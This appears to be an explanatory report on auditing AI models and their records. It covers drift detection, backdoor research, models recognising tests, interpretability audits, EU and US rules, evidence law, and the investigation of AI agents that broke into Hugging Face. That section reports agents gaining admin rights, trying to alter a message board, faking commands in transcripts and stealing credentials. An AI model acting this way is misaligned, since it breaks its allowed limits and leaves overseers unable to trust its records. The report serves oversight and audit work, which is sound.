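Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, shows how an auditor could measure a test's sensitivity. The auditor first compares two sets of answers from the same model to measure how much they differ by chance, then retrains the model by known amounts to find how small a change the test detects. If the test finds no change in a new case, the auditor reports how large a change it could have missed. With 180 prompts on each of two topics, the method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points in how often a model behaved as intended.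 An auditor of a language model should expect roughly this resolution, which is far coarser than the thresholds in Nagaraj's simulations, where the exact output probabilities were available.

### Why frequent measurement does not reveal slow drift

Suppose the lender's debt weight moves at random by about 0.01 a night, and training pushes it down by 0.0005 a night. After 120 nights, the steady push alone would take it from −0.30 to −0.36. The random movements partly cancel, but they still typically add up to 0.01 × √120, or about 0.11. An auditor who sees a net change of −0.06 therefore can't tell whether it came from training or chance.

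She might hope to do better by recording the weight every hour instead of every night. Suppose she takes n measurements over a period T, and the random movement has a variance of σ² per unit of time. Each interval lasts T/n, and an estimate of the drift's speed from one interval has a variance of nσ²/T. Averaging the n estimates divides the variance by n:

(1/n) × (nσ²/T) = σ²/T

Dividing the same period into more intervals does not help, because it gives her more estimates but makes each one noisier in the same proportion. Only observing for longer helps. For the steady push to reach twice the typical random movement, she would have to wait (2 × 0.01 / 0.0005)² = 1,600 nights, or more than four years.

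Nagaraj tested a statistic that might seem to get around this. It adds up the distance the weight travels in each interval, ignoring direction, and divides the total by the square root of the summed squares. He simulated a single weight with and without a strong drift and averaged the results over 20 runs:

| Measurements | Ratio without drift | Ratio with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25.3 | 25.3 |
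| 5,000 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 20,000 | 112.8 | 112.8 |
| 80,000 | 225.7 | 225.7 |

The ratio closely follows √(2n/π), so it reflects only the number of measurements. Making an interval four times shorter cuts the drift within it to a quarter but only halves the random movement. At 80,000 measurements, the typical random step was 57 times the drift in the same interval.

Comparing the start with the end worked much better. The net movement was about 0.8 times its expected random size without drift and about 5 times with it. But this drift was five times the typical random movement over the whole period, while the push on the lender's debt weight is only about half the typical random movement after 120 nights.

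The difficulty of estimating drift is a separate limit from the detection floor, although Nagaraj treats it as an instance of that floor. With genuine snapshots, the auditor knows exactly how far the debt weight has moved and can calculate the effect on any applicant. She can't tell from the weight's path alone whether training was pushing it steadily or where it will go next. If the lender kept the training data, she can look there for a cause.

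### What the weights reveal about behaviour

With the lender's model, the auditor can learn everything about the scores from the weights. With a language model, she can calculate the response to any input, but she can't try every input, and nobody can derive a general rule of behaviour from billions of weights. Reuel and colleagues list verifying a model's properties among the field's open problems.

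*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can give certain simple kinds of model a hidden behaviour that no efficient method can find, even with the complete weights and training data. The proof doesn't cover large language models. The paper suggests that checking the training itself could guard against such behaviour, provided that the auditor supplies the random numbers or can confirm that they are genuinely random. Replaying the training with unverified random numbers from the provider would not be enough.

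Later papers describe defences against hidden behaviour that work in some cases. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that a defender can sometimes remove a hidden behaviour without finding it, if the correct answers follow a simple enough rule.

Suppose the right credit score is a weighted sum of the applicant's figures. The auditor could take the applicant with figures of 1, 2, 1 and 1, split her figures at random into two imaginary applicants, such as 0.4, 1.5, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6, 0.5, 0.8, 0.3, and run the model on those instead. With the January weights they score −0.14 and 0.34, which add up to her 0.20. A hidden rule that applied only to her exact figures would not affect the total. The actual method chooses its inputs more carefully, so that each one looks like a typical case.

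In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues asked whether a defender can tell if a particular input triggers a hidden behaviour. The defender can do so for models simple enough to be learned efficiently from examples, if the attacker must use a randomly chosen trigger. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method works for the much broader class of all moderate-size circuits.

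The most recent reply, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), concerns behaviour that enters a model only through the labels on its training examples. Kaneko proved that a defender with full access could reconstruct the hidden rule by repeating the attacker's training procedure with as many labelled examples as the attacker used. But the defender first needs examples of inputs that trigger the behaviour, which an unsuspecting auditor won't have. Kaneko also points out that reconstructing a rule is different from detecting that one exists.

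### Tests that look like tests

An auditor who tests a language model assumes that it responds to her as it would to a real user. Recent models can often tell an evaluation from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts from both settings and asked which were evaluations. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would correctly pick out the evaluation 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

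This measures whether a model can recognise a test, not whether it behaves differently as a result. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not their written reasoning mentioned being tested. He also cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model had learned to cheat during training. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, the model did well on chat tests but still misbehaved when carrying out tasks as an agent.

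*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model referred to being evaluated so often that the results would have been unreliable. Genuine weights can help with this problem because they let an auditor examine and adjust the model's internal activations. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently during tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users.

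A test can also mislead because of an ordinary setting, such as whether the model reasons in writing before it answers. Kaplan retrained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can do this, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning switched off, the model's behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. With reasoning switched on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, and a change appeared only at 90%.

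The weights and their hash were the same in both tests, so an auditor needs a record of the reasoning setting as well as the weights. Kaplan recommends testing safety with reasoning both on and off. His results come from deliberately retrained small models, so they don't show how often this happens in commercial services.

### What interpretability audits have found

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its activations and weights. *AuditBench* (2026) tested how much this helps an audit by giving an AI agent different sets of tools to investigate 56 language models that had been trained to have hidden behaviours. Interpretability tools could help, but the agent did best with tools that needed no access to the weights, particularly ones that used other models to generate a wide variety of prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't improve the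 agent's results.

Models were also easier to audit when the researchers had trained the behaviour in with documents describing it rather than demonstrations of it. Further training not to confess made the audits harder. If an audit of this kind finds nothing, the auditor can't conclude that there is nothing to find, even if she is certain she has the right weights.

Kaplan's results gave more support for examining a model's internals. He used a published tool that measures how far a model's activations have moved in directions associated with particular traits. In the reasoning model, these readings rose steadily with the share of harmful advice, even while the answers stayed the same.

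The difference may come from the task. Kaplan compared a retrained model with versions whose training he knew, and looked for specific traits, while the agent in *AuditBench* had to discover an unknown behaviour. An auditor with genuine January and June snapshots can make Kaplan's kind of comparison. Kaplan also credits Fierro and Roger (2026) with preliminary evidence that this sort of harmful retraining leaves signs in the changed weights. His comparison still depends on knowing which traits to look for.

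### Combining continuous records with direct inspection

Nagaraj recommends both continuous telemetry and periodic inspection of the weights, because each can reveal what the other misses. When the lender changed the savings weight to −0.90, the logged divergence on the test set was zero, but anyone comparing the January and June weights would have noticed the change at once. An inspector who came every three months would have missed a model that ran for one week in June, while a complete log would show it. Inspectors can also use the log to find the updates that changed the outputs most.

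Deciding how often to inspect is harder. If undetected drift moves the weights by at most μ a night and the auditor can tolerate a total movement of ε, she should inspect at least once every ε/μ nights. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a drift of 0.0005 a night, that is every 100 nights. But if the true drift is 0.002 a night, the weights will have moved by 0.20 by the first inspection, and she should have inspected every 25 nights.

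Nagaraj acknowledges that the drift rate "must be estimated or assumed" and that the schedule is only as reliable as this figure. The rate is hard to estimate from telemetry, for the reason given above. In the debt-weight example, the auditor would need 1,600 nights of data to distinguish a drift of 0.0005 from none, but she wants to inspect after 100. The formula also measures tolerance as a distance in the weights, which is a poor guide to the model's behaviour.

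The auditor would do better to base the inspection schedule on a limit that the lender has to prove than on an assumed rate. Suppose the lender proves every night that the update is no larger than 0.001. After 18 nights the total movement can't exceed 0.018, which is below the 0.019 or so needed to turn the applicant's January approval into a refusal. For large networks such limits are too loose to be useful, so the auditor has to base the schedule on the cost of an inspection and the harm a bad model could do between inspections.

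The choice of dates matters less if the lender keeps every night's weights. A late inspection would let a harmful change continue for longer, but the auditor could still find out when the change began and whom it affected.

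## What records do laws, standards and investigations rely on now?

Storing every night's weights costs the lender money and could produce evidence against it, so it may not do so unless required. The main European and US rules for credit models call for logs or documentation, but not for a tamper-evident history or proof of the model's state.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific items to record only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The provider of a credit model therefore has to decide what to log, and could, for example, record each application, score and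 version number without recording a hash of the weights.

Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Banks must keep these logs with the records that financial-services law requires, and that law may set a longer period. Where only the minimum applies, a lender could lawfully delete the log of a loan refused in June before an auditor arrived in January.

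After a substantial change, a high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. For models that keep learning, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment. The lender could therefore describe its nightly updates in advance, with limits on them, and continue without a new assessment. An auditor could check whether the June model was still within those limits by comparing the January and June weights or checking a delta proof, but the Act doesn't require the lender to keep the old weights or produce a proof. The lender must describe its changes in technical documentation and keep that for ten years, but the description is only the lender's own account.

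None of these duties apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Since August 2026, Articles 91 and 92 have let the European Commission demand documents about general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and evaluate the models themselves, with access to the source code if necessary. This allows much closer inspection than a log does, but the Commission can examine an old version only if the provider kept it. Models that a company uses only internally may escape some of the rules. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Europe's reporting rules may not cover the research model that carried out most of that breach, whose investigation is described below.

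### US bank guidance

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management.

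Under the 2011 guidance, banks were expected to review each model at least once a year. The new text sets no interval and leaves each bank to decide when a change is large enough to need a new validation. A lender that updates its model every night therefore has a reason to validate more often, but the text gives no threshold for deciding when an update requires it.

Nagaraj argues that model-risk guidance assumes a fixed model in a changing environment. The 2026 text partly supports this. Its monitoring section lists changes in products, customers, data and markets, but not changes that a model makes to itself. However, it ties the timing of validation to model changes, so it does not treat models as entirely fixed.

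The guidance is of little use to an auditor who needs old records. The Federal Reserve calls a model inventory common practice and says documentation helps banks track recommendations and exceptions, but it doesn't mention version logs, hashes or stored weights. The lender's approval threshold may not count as part of a model, because the definition excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them.

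The current guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Nagaraj meant his telemetry to satisfy bank guidance, but he designed it for generative models that retrain themselves, which the current guidance doesn't cover. The guidance does apply to the lender's simple credit model.

The OCC partly filled this gap in November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. The OCC (2026) ties the strength of a bank's controls to the possible consequences of a failure, not to how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists as one of the framework's considerations whether a bank keeps enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions. This comes closer than the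 April guidance to what the auditor needs, since reconstructing a decision requires the model version, its instructions and its inputs. However, the framework imposes no new requirements on banks.

The three US regulatory agencies have asked banks whether they can track and audit the decisions of AI agents, according to an October Reuters report carried in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

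Regulation B, which implements the US federal law against credit discrimination, requires lenders to keep a consumer's application and the information they used to evaluate it for 25 months after notifying her of the decision. That should help the applicant by preserving her figures, but the rule doesn't mention a model's weights or version.

### Published standards and drafts

A company can also follow a technical standard, either voluntarily or because a customer or regulator requires it. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, has been in force since 2023. Under one of its controls, an organisation should keep event logs at least while a system is in use. A separate standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a draft in 2025. An auditor should not assume from the title of either standard that following it would prove which weights were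 running.

A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has an architecture for supply chain records called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). A company signs a statement about a product and registers it in an append-only log, which returns a receipt proving the statement is there. The lender could register the hash of each night's model this way. As with signed model files, the receipt would not prove that the registered model was the one scoring applicants.

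The IETF's site hosts some documents that the group hasn't endorsed. Anyone can submit an individual draft, which expires after six months unless its author renews it. A draft may later be published as an RFC, part of the IETF's numbered series, but not every RFC is a standard. For example, RFC 9162, the log specification by Laurie and colleagues, is classed as experimental.

Chang (2026), in *Delta-1*, proposes a format for receipts about individual AI decisions. It is an individual draft with an expiry date of 18 October 2026, and it builds on the SCITT architecture, which Chang listed in April as work in progress. Despite the name, Delta-1 has nothing to do with the difference between two models. Its receipt declares a decision valid if three conditions hold:

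- Software recorded the steps of the decision in a hash-linked log and sealed it.
- The company running the AI model could not work out the customer's strategy from the questions it received.
- An authorised person signed off the decision.

The receipt can include a hash of the request, the responses and the model names. A name is much weaker evidence than a hash of the weights, because a provider can retrain a model and keep its name. The customer, not the AI vendor, holds the signing key. In the example, the customer would be the lender, so the format would give the lender some protection against its vendor but do little to protect the applicant from the lender. Chang acknowledges that without trusted hardware the receipt is "ultimately a software self-report", so a valid receipt could still name the wrong model.

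### Records as evidence in court

Suppose the applicant sues the lender in a US federal court and wants to rely on the lender's log. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, she has to offer enough evidence for a jury to find that the log is what she claims it is. Amendments in 2017 added two situations in which a written certificate can replace a live witness. Rule 902(13) covers a record from an electronic system, if a qualified person certifies that the system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers a copy of electronic data, if a qualified person certifies that it matches the original. Experts usually check the match by comparing hashes.

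This comparison proves less than the tamper-evident logs described earlier, because it only checks the copy against the file as it stood on the day of copying. If the lender rewrote a February entry in May and the expert copied the log in June, the two hashes would still match.

A certificate also doesn't establish that the contents are true. The committee that drafted the rules gives the example of a certified spreadsheet: the certificate establishes that it came from the computer, but the other side can still argue that the information in it is unreliable. The lender's false report of an update of size 0.010 could therefore have a valid certificate.

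The hearsay rule restricts the use of out-of-court statements to prove what they assert, but it exempts an opponent's own statements, so the applicant can use an entry written by the lender's staff against the lender. If the lender offers the same entry in its defence, it usually has to show that it kept the log as a routine business record, and the applicant can object that the circumstances make the record untrustworthy. Nightly hashes held by an outside party would help the lender answer that objection. Courts often find that the hearsay rule does not cover entries a machine makes by itself, but the lender would still have to show that the machine worked properly.

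Financial auditors judge evidence partly by where it comes from. Under the PCAOB standard that supplied the tests of accuracy and completeness, evidence from a knowledgeable outside source is more reliable than evidence from the company alone. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence she gets through someone else. A company's internal records are more reliable if it has effective controls over them.

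### The Hugging Face investigation

A recent investigation shows how hard it can be to meet these tests. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers study how the agents had behaved, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

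The team spent six days at OpenAI. It accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. Unlike the lender's auditor, the team had to consider two parties that might have falsified the records. One was OpenAI, which supplied them, and the other was the agents, which had tried to tamper with them.

OpenAI mainly provided about 1,300 transcripts, each with the reasoning and actions of one agent, and a copy of 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had improvised to communicate with one another. These entries contained more than 70,000 messages and files. The team could request more data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems itself. It questioned nine OpenAI researchers but could not run the main model involved, an unreleased research model that OpenAI had shut down and encrypted after the incident.

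### What the investigators could check

The first set of about 285 transcripts was a poor basis for general conclusions because OpenAI had assembled it by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could have left out agents that behaved differently. After the team raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited it back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. OpenAI had selected these by searching for any agent that had used the message board.

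The team tested whether the larger set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90%. Many transcripts had lost some material, partly because the agents' working environments had been restarted.

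This was a good test because the board and the transcripts recorded the same events separately, so comparing them could reveal gaps in either. The test could not detect agents that had never used the board. The team found that some agents had also exchanged files through outside services, although its searches suggested that these carried only a small share of the communication.

The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the team also had to estimate when they happened. It checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

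The best independent evidence came from Hugging Face, which had logged more than 17,000 attack events, according to The Record. OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies compared findings. OpenAI had found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Each company had made its records for its own purposes, so the match is strong evidence that they were investigating the same attack. It is much weaker evidence of what the agents did inside OpenAI, where Hugging Face kept no logs.

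OpenAI also hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's report and had not seen it before publication. The public therefore depends on OpenAI and its advisers for an account of much of what happened inside OpenAI's network.

### What they could not establish

Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that agents had altered the message board. Agents had gained administrator rights over the servers that held it by 19 July, and OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The transcripts contained only unsuccessful attempts to edit or delete messages. The team thought significant changes were unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make them, but it could not check what happened on 19 July because it had no transcripts from that day.

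The transcripts were not fully accurate either. In about 7% of them, agents had faked at least one command, so the transcript showed a different command from the one the agent had run. The fakes the team found were small experiments and easy to spot. A more ambitious forgery might have left no trace in the transcript, but the team would have expected to see intermediate attempts first and saw none.

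OpenAI said it had not redacted the transcripts, and the team noticed no signs of redaction. The team could not rule out that a small part of the activity came from models other than the two it identified.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out earlier incidents in May and the later attack on its own systems. The scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the team's private report. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from what they note in the text, no redaction was important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about drafting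 and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

Finally, the records were too long for people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the team gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The team noticed no deliberate deception but was not confident it would have detected any.

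### Which schemes would have helped

Several of these gaps have fairly simple remedies:

| Gap | What would have helped | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Agents might have edited the message board | Hashes of new entries, sent every few minutes to a store the agents couldn't reach | Changes made before the next hash was sent |
| Agents faked commands in transcripts | A second log of commands, made outside the agents' environment | Whether agents had tampered with that log too |
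| Transcripts lost material | Numbered records, with the latest number stored elsewhere | What the missing records contained |
| Another model might have taken part | Signed outputs tied to a hash of the weights | Why the model acted as it did |
| Readers saw only selected quotations | A published Merkle root for all the transcripts, with an inclusion proof for each quotation | Whether OpenAI had included every transcript |

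The first remedy would have been the most useful. If an outside store had received hashes up to 18 July, the agents could not have used their new access on 19 July to rewrite earlier messages undetected.

The second is harder to build. The log by He and Yu, described earlier, is reliable only if the software that writes it does not falsify the records. In this case, some agents gained full control of the machines that hosted their test environments, so they might have been able to tamper with even a log kept on the host machine. Recording the traffic on a separate machine would be safer.

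Delta proofs would have added little, because nobody suspected OpenAI of secretly changing the weights. Replay would be more relevant to why the model behaved as it did. The Next Web reports that OpenAI found training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. To test that finding, an outsider would need the saved states, the training tasks and the rewards. OpenAI has moved the model's saved states to restricted storage. If it gave an outsider hashes of those states now, a later investigator could confirm that she had received the same ones.

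METR has set out what a full investigation would need, according to The Decoder. Its list can be compared with what the team had:

| What METR says investigators need | What the team had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments to recreate incidents | Most of the relevant transcripts |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
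| Ability to search the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, because training was out of scope |

This kind of access would have answered more of the open questions than any cryptographic scheme. For example, rerunning the main model in similar situations could show how readily it repeats the behaviour, which a hash cannot show. Better records would still have been hard to read through, because a complete set would have been even longer.

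OpenAI had also failed to act on records it had. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the test and the message board, but those on call decided the test could continue. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later.

### Embedded evaluators and outside auditors

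In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that third-party evaluators have a more permanent role, working inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

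Unlike Wijk and colleagues, an evaluator who is already in place could receive hashes of the logs and model states as the company creates them, before anyone knows which ones will matter. To use the hashes after an incident, she would also need the right to obtain the files behind them, run the models and choose the period to investigate.
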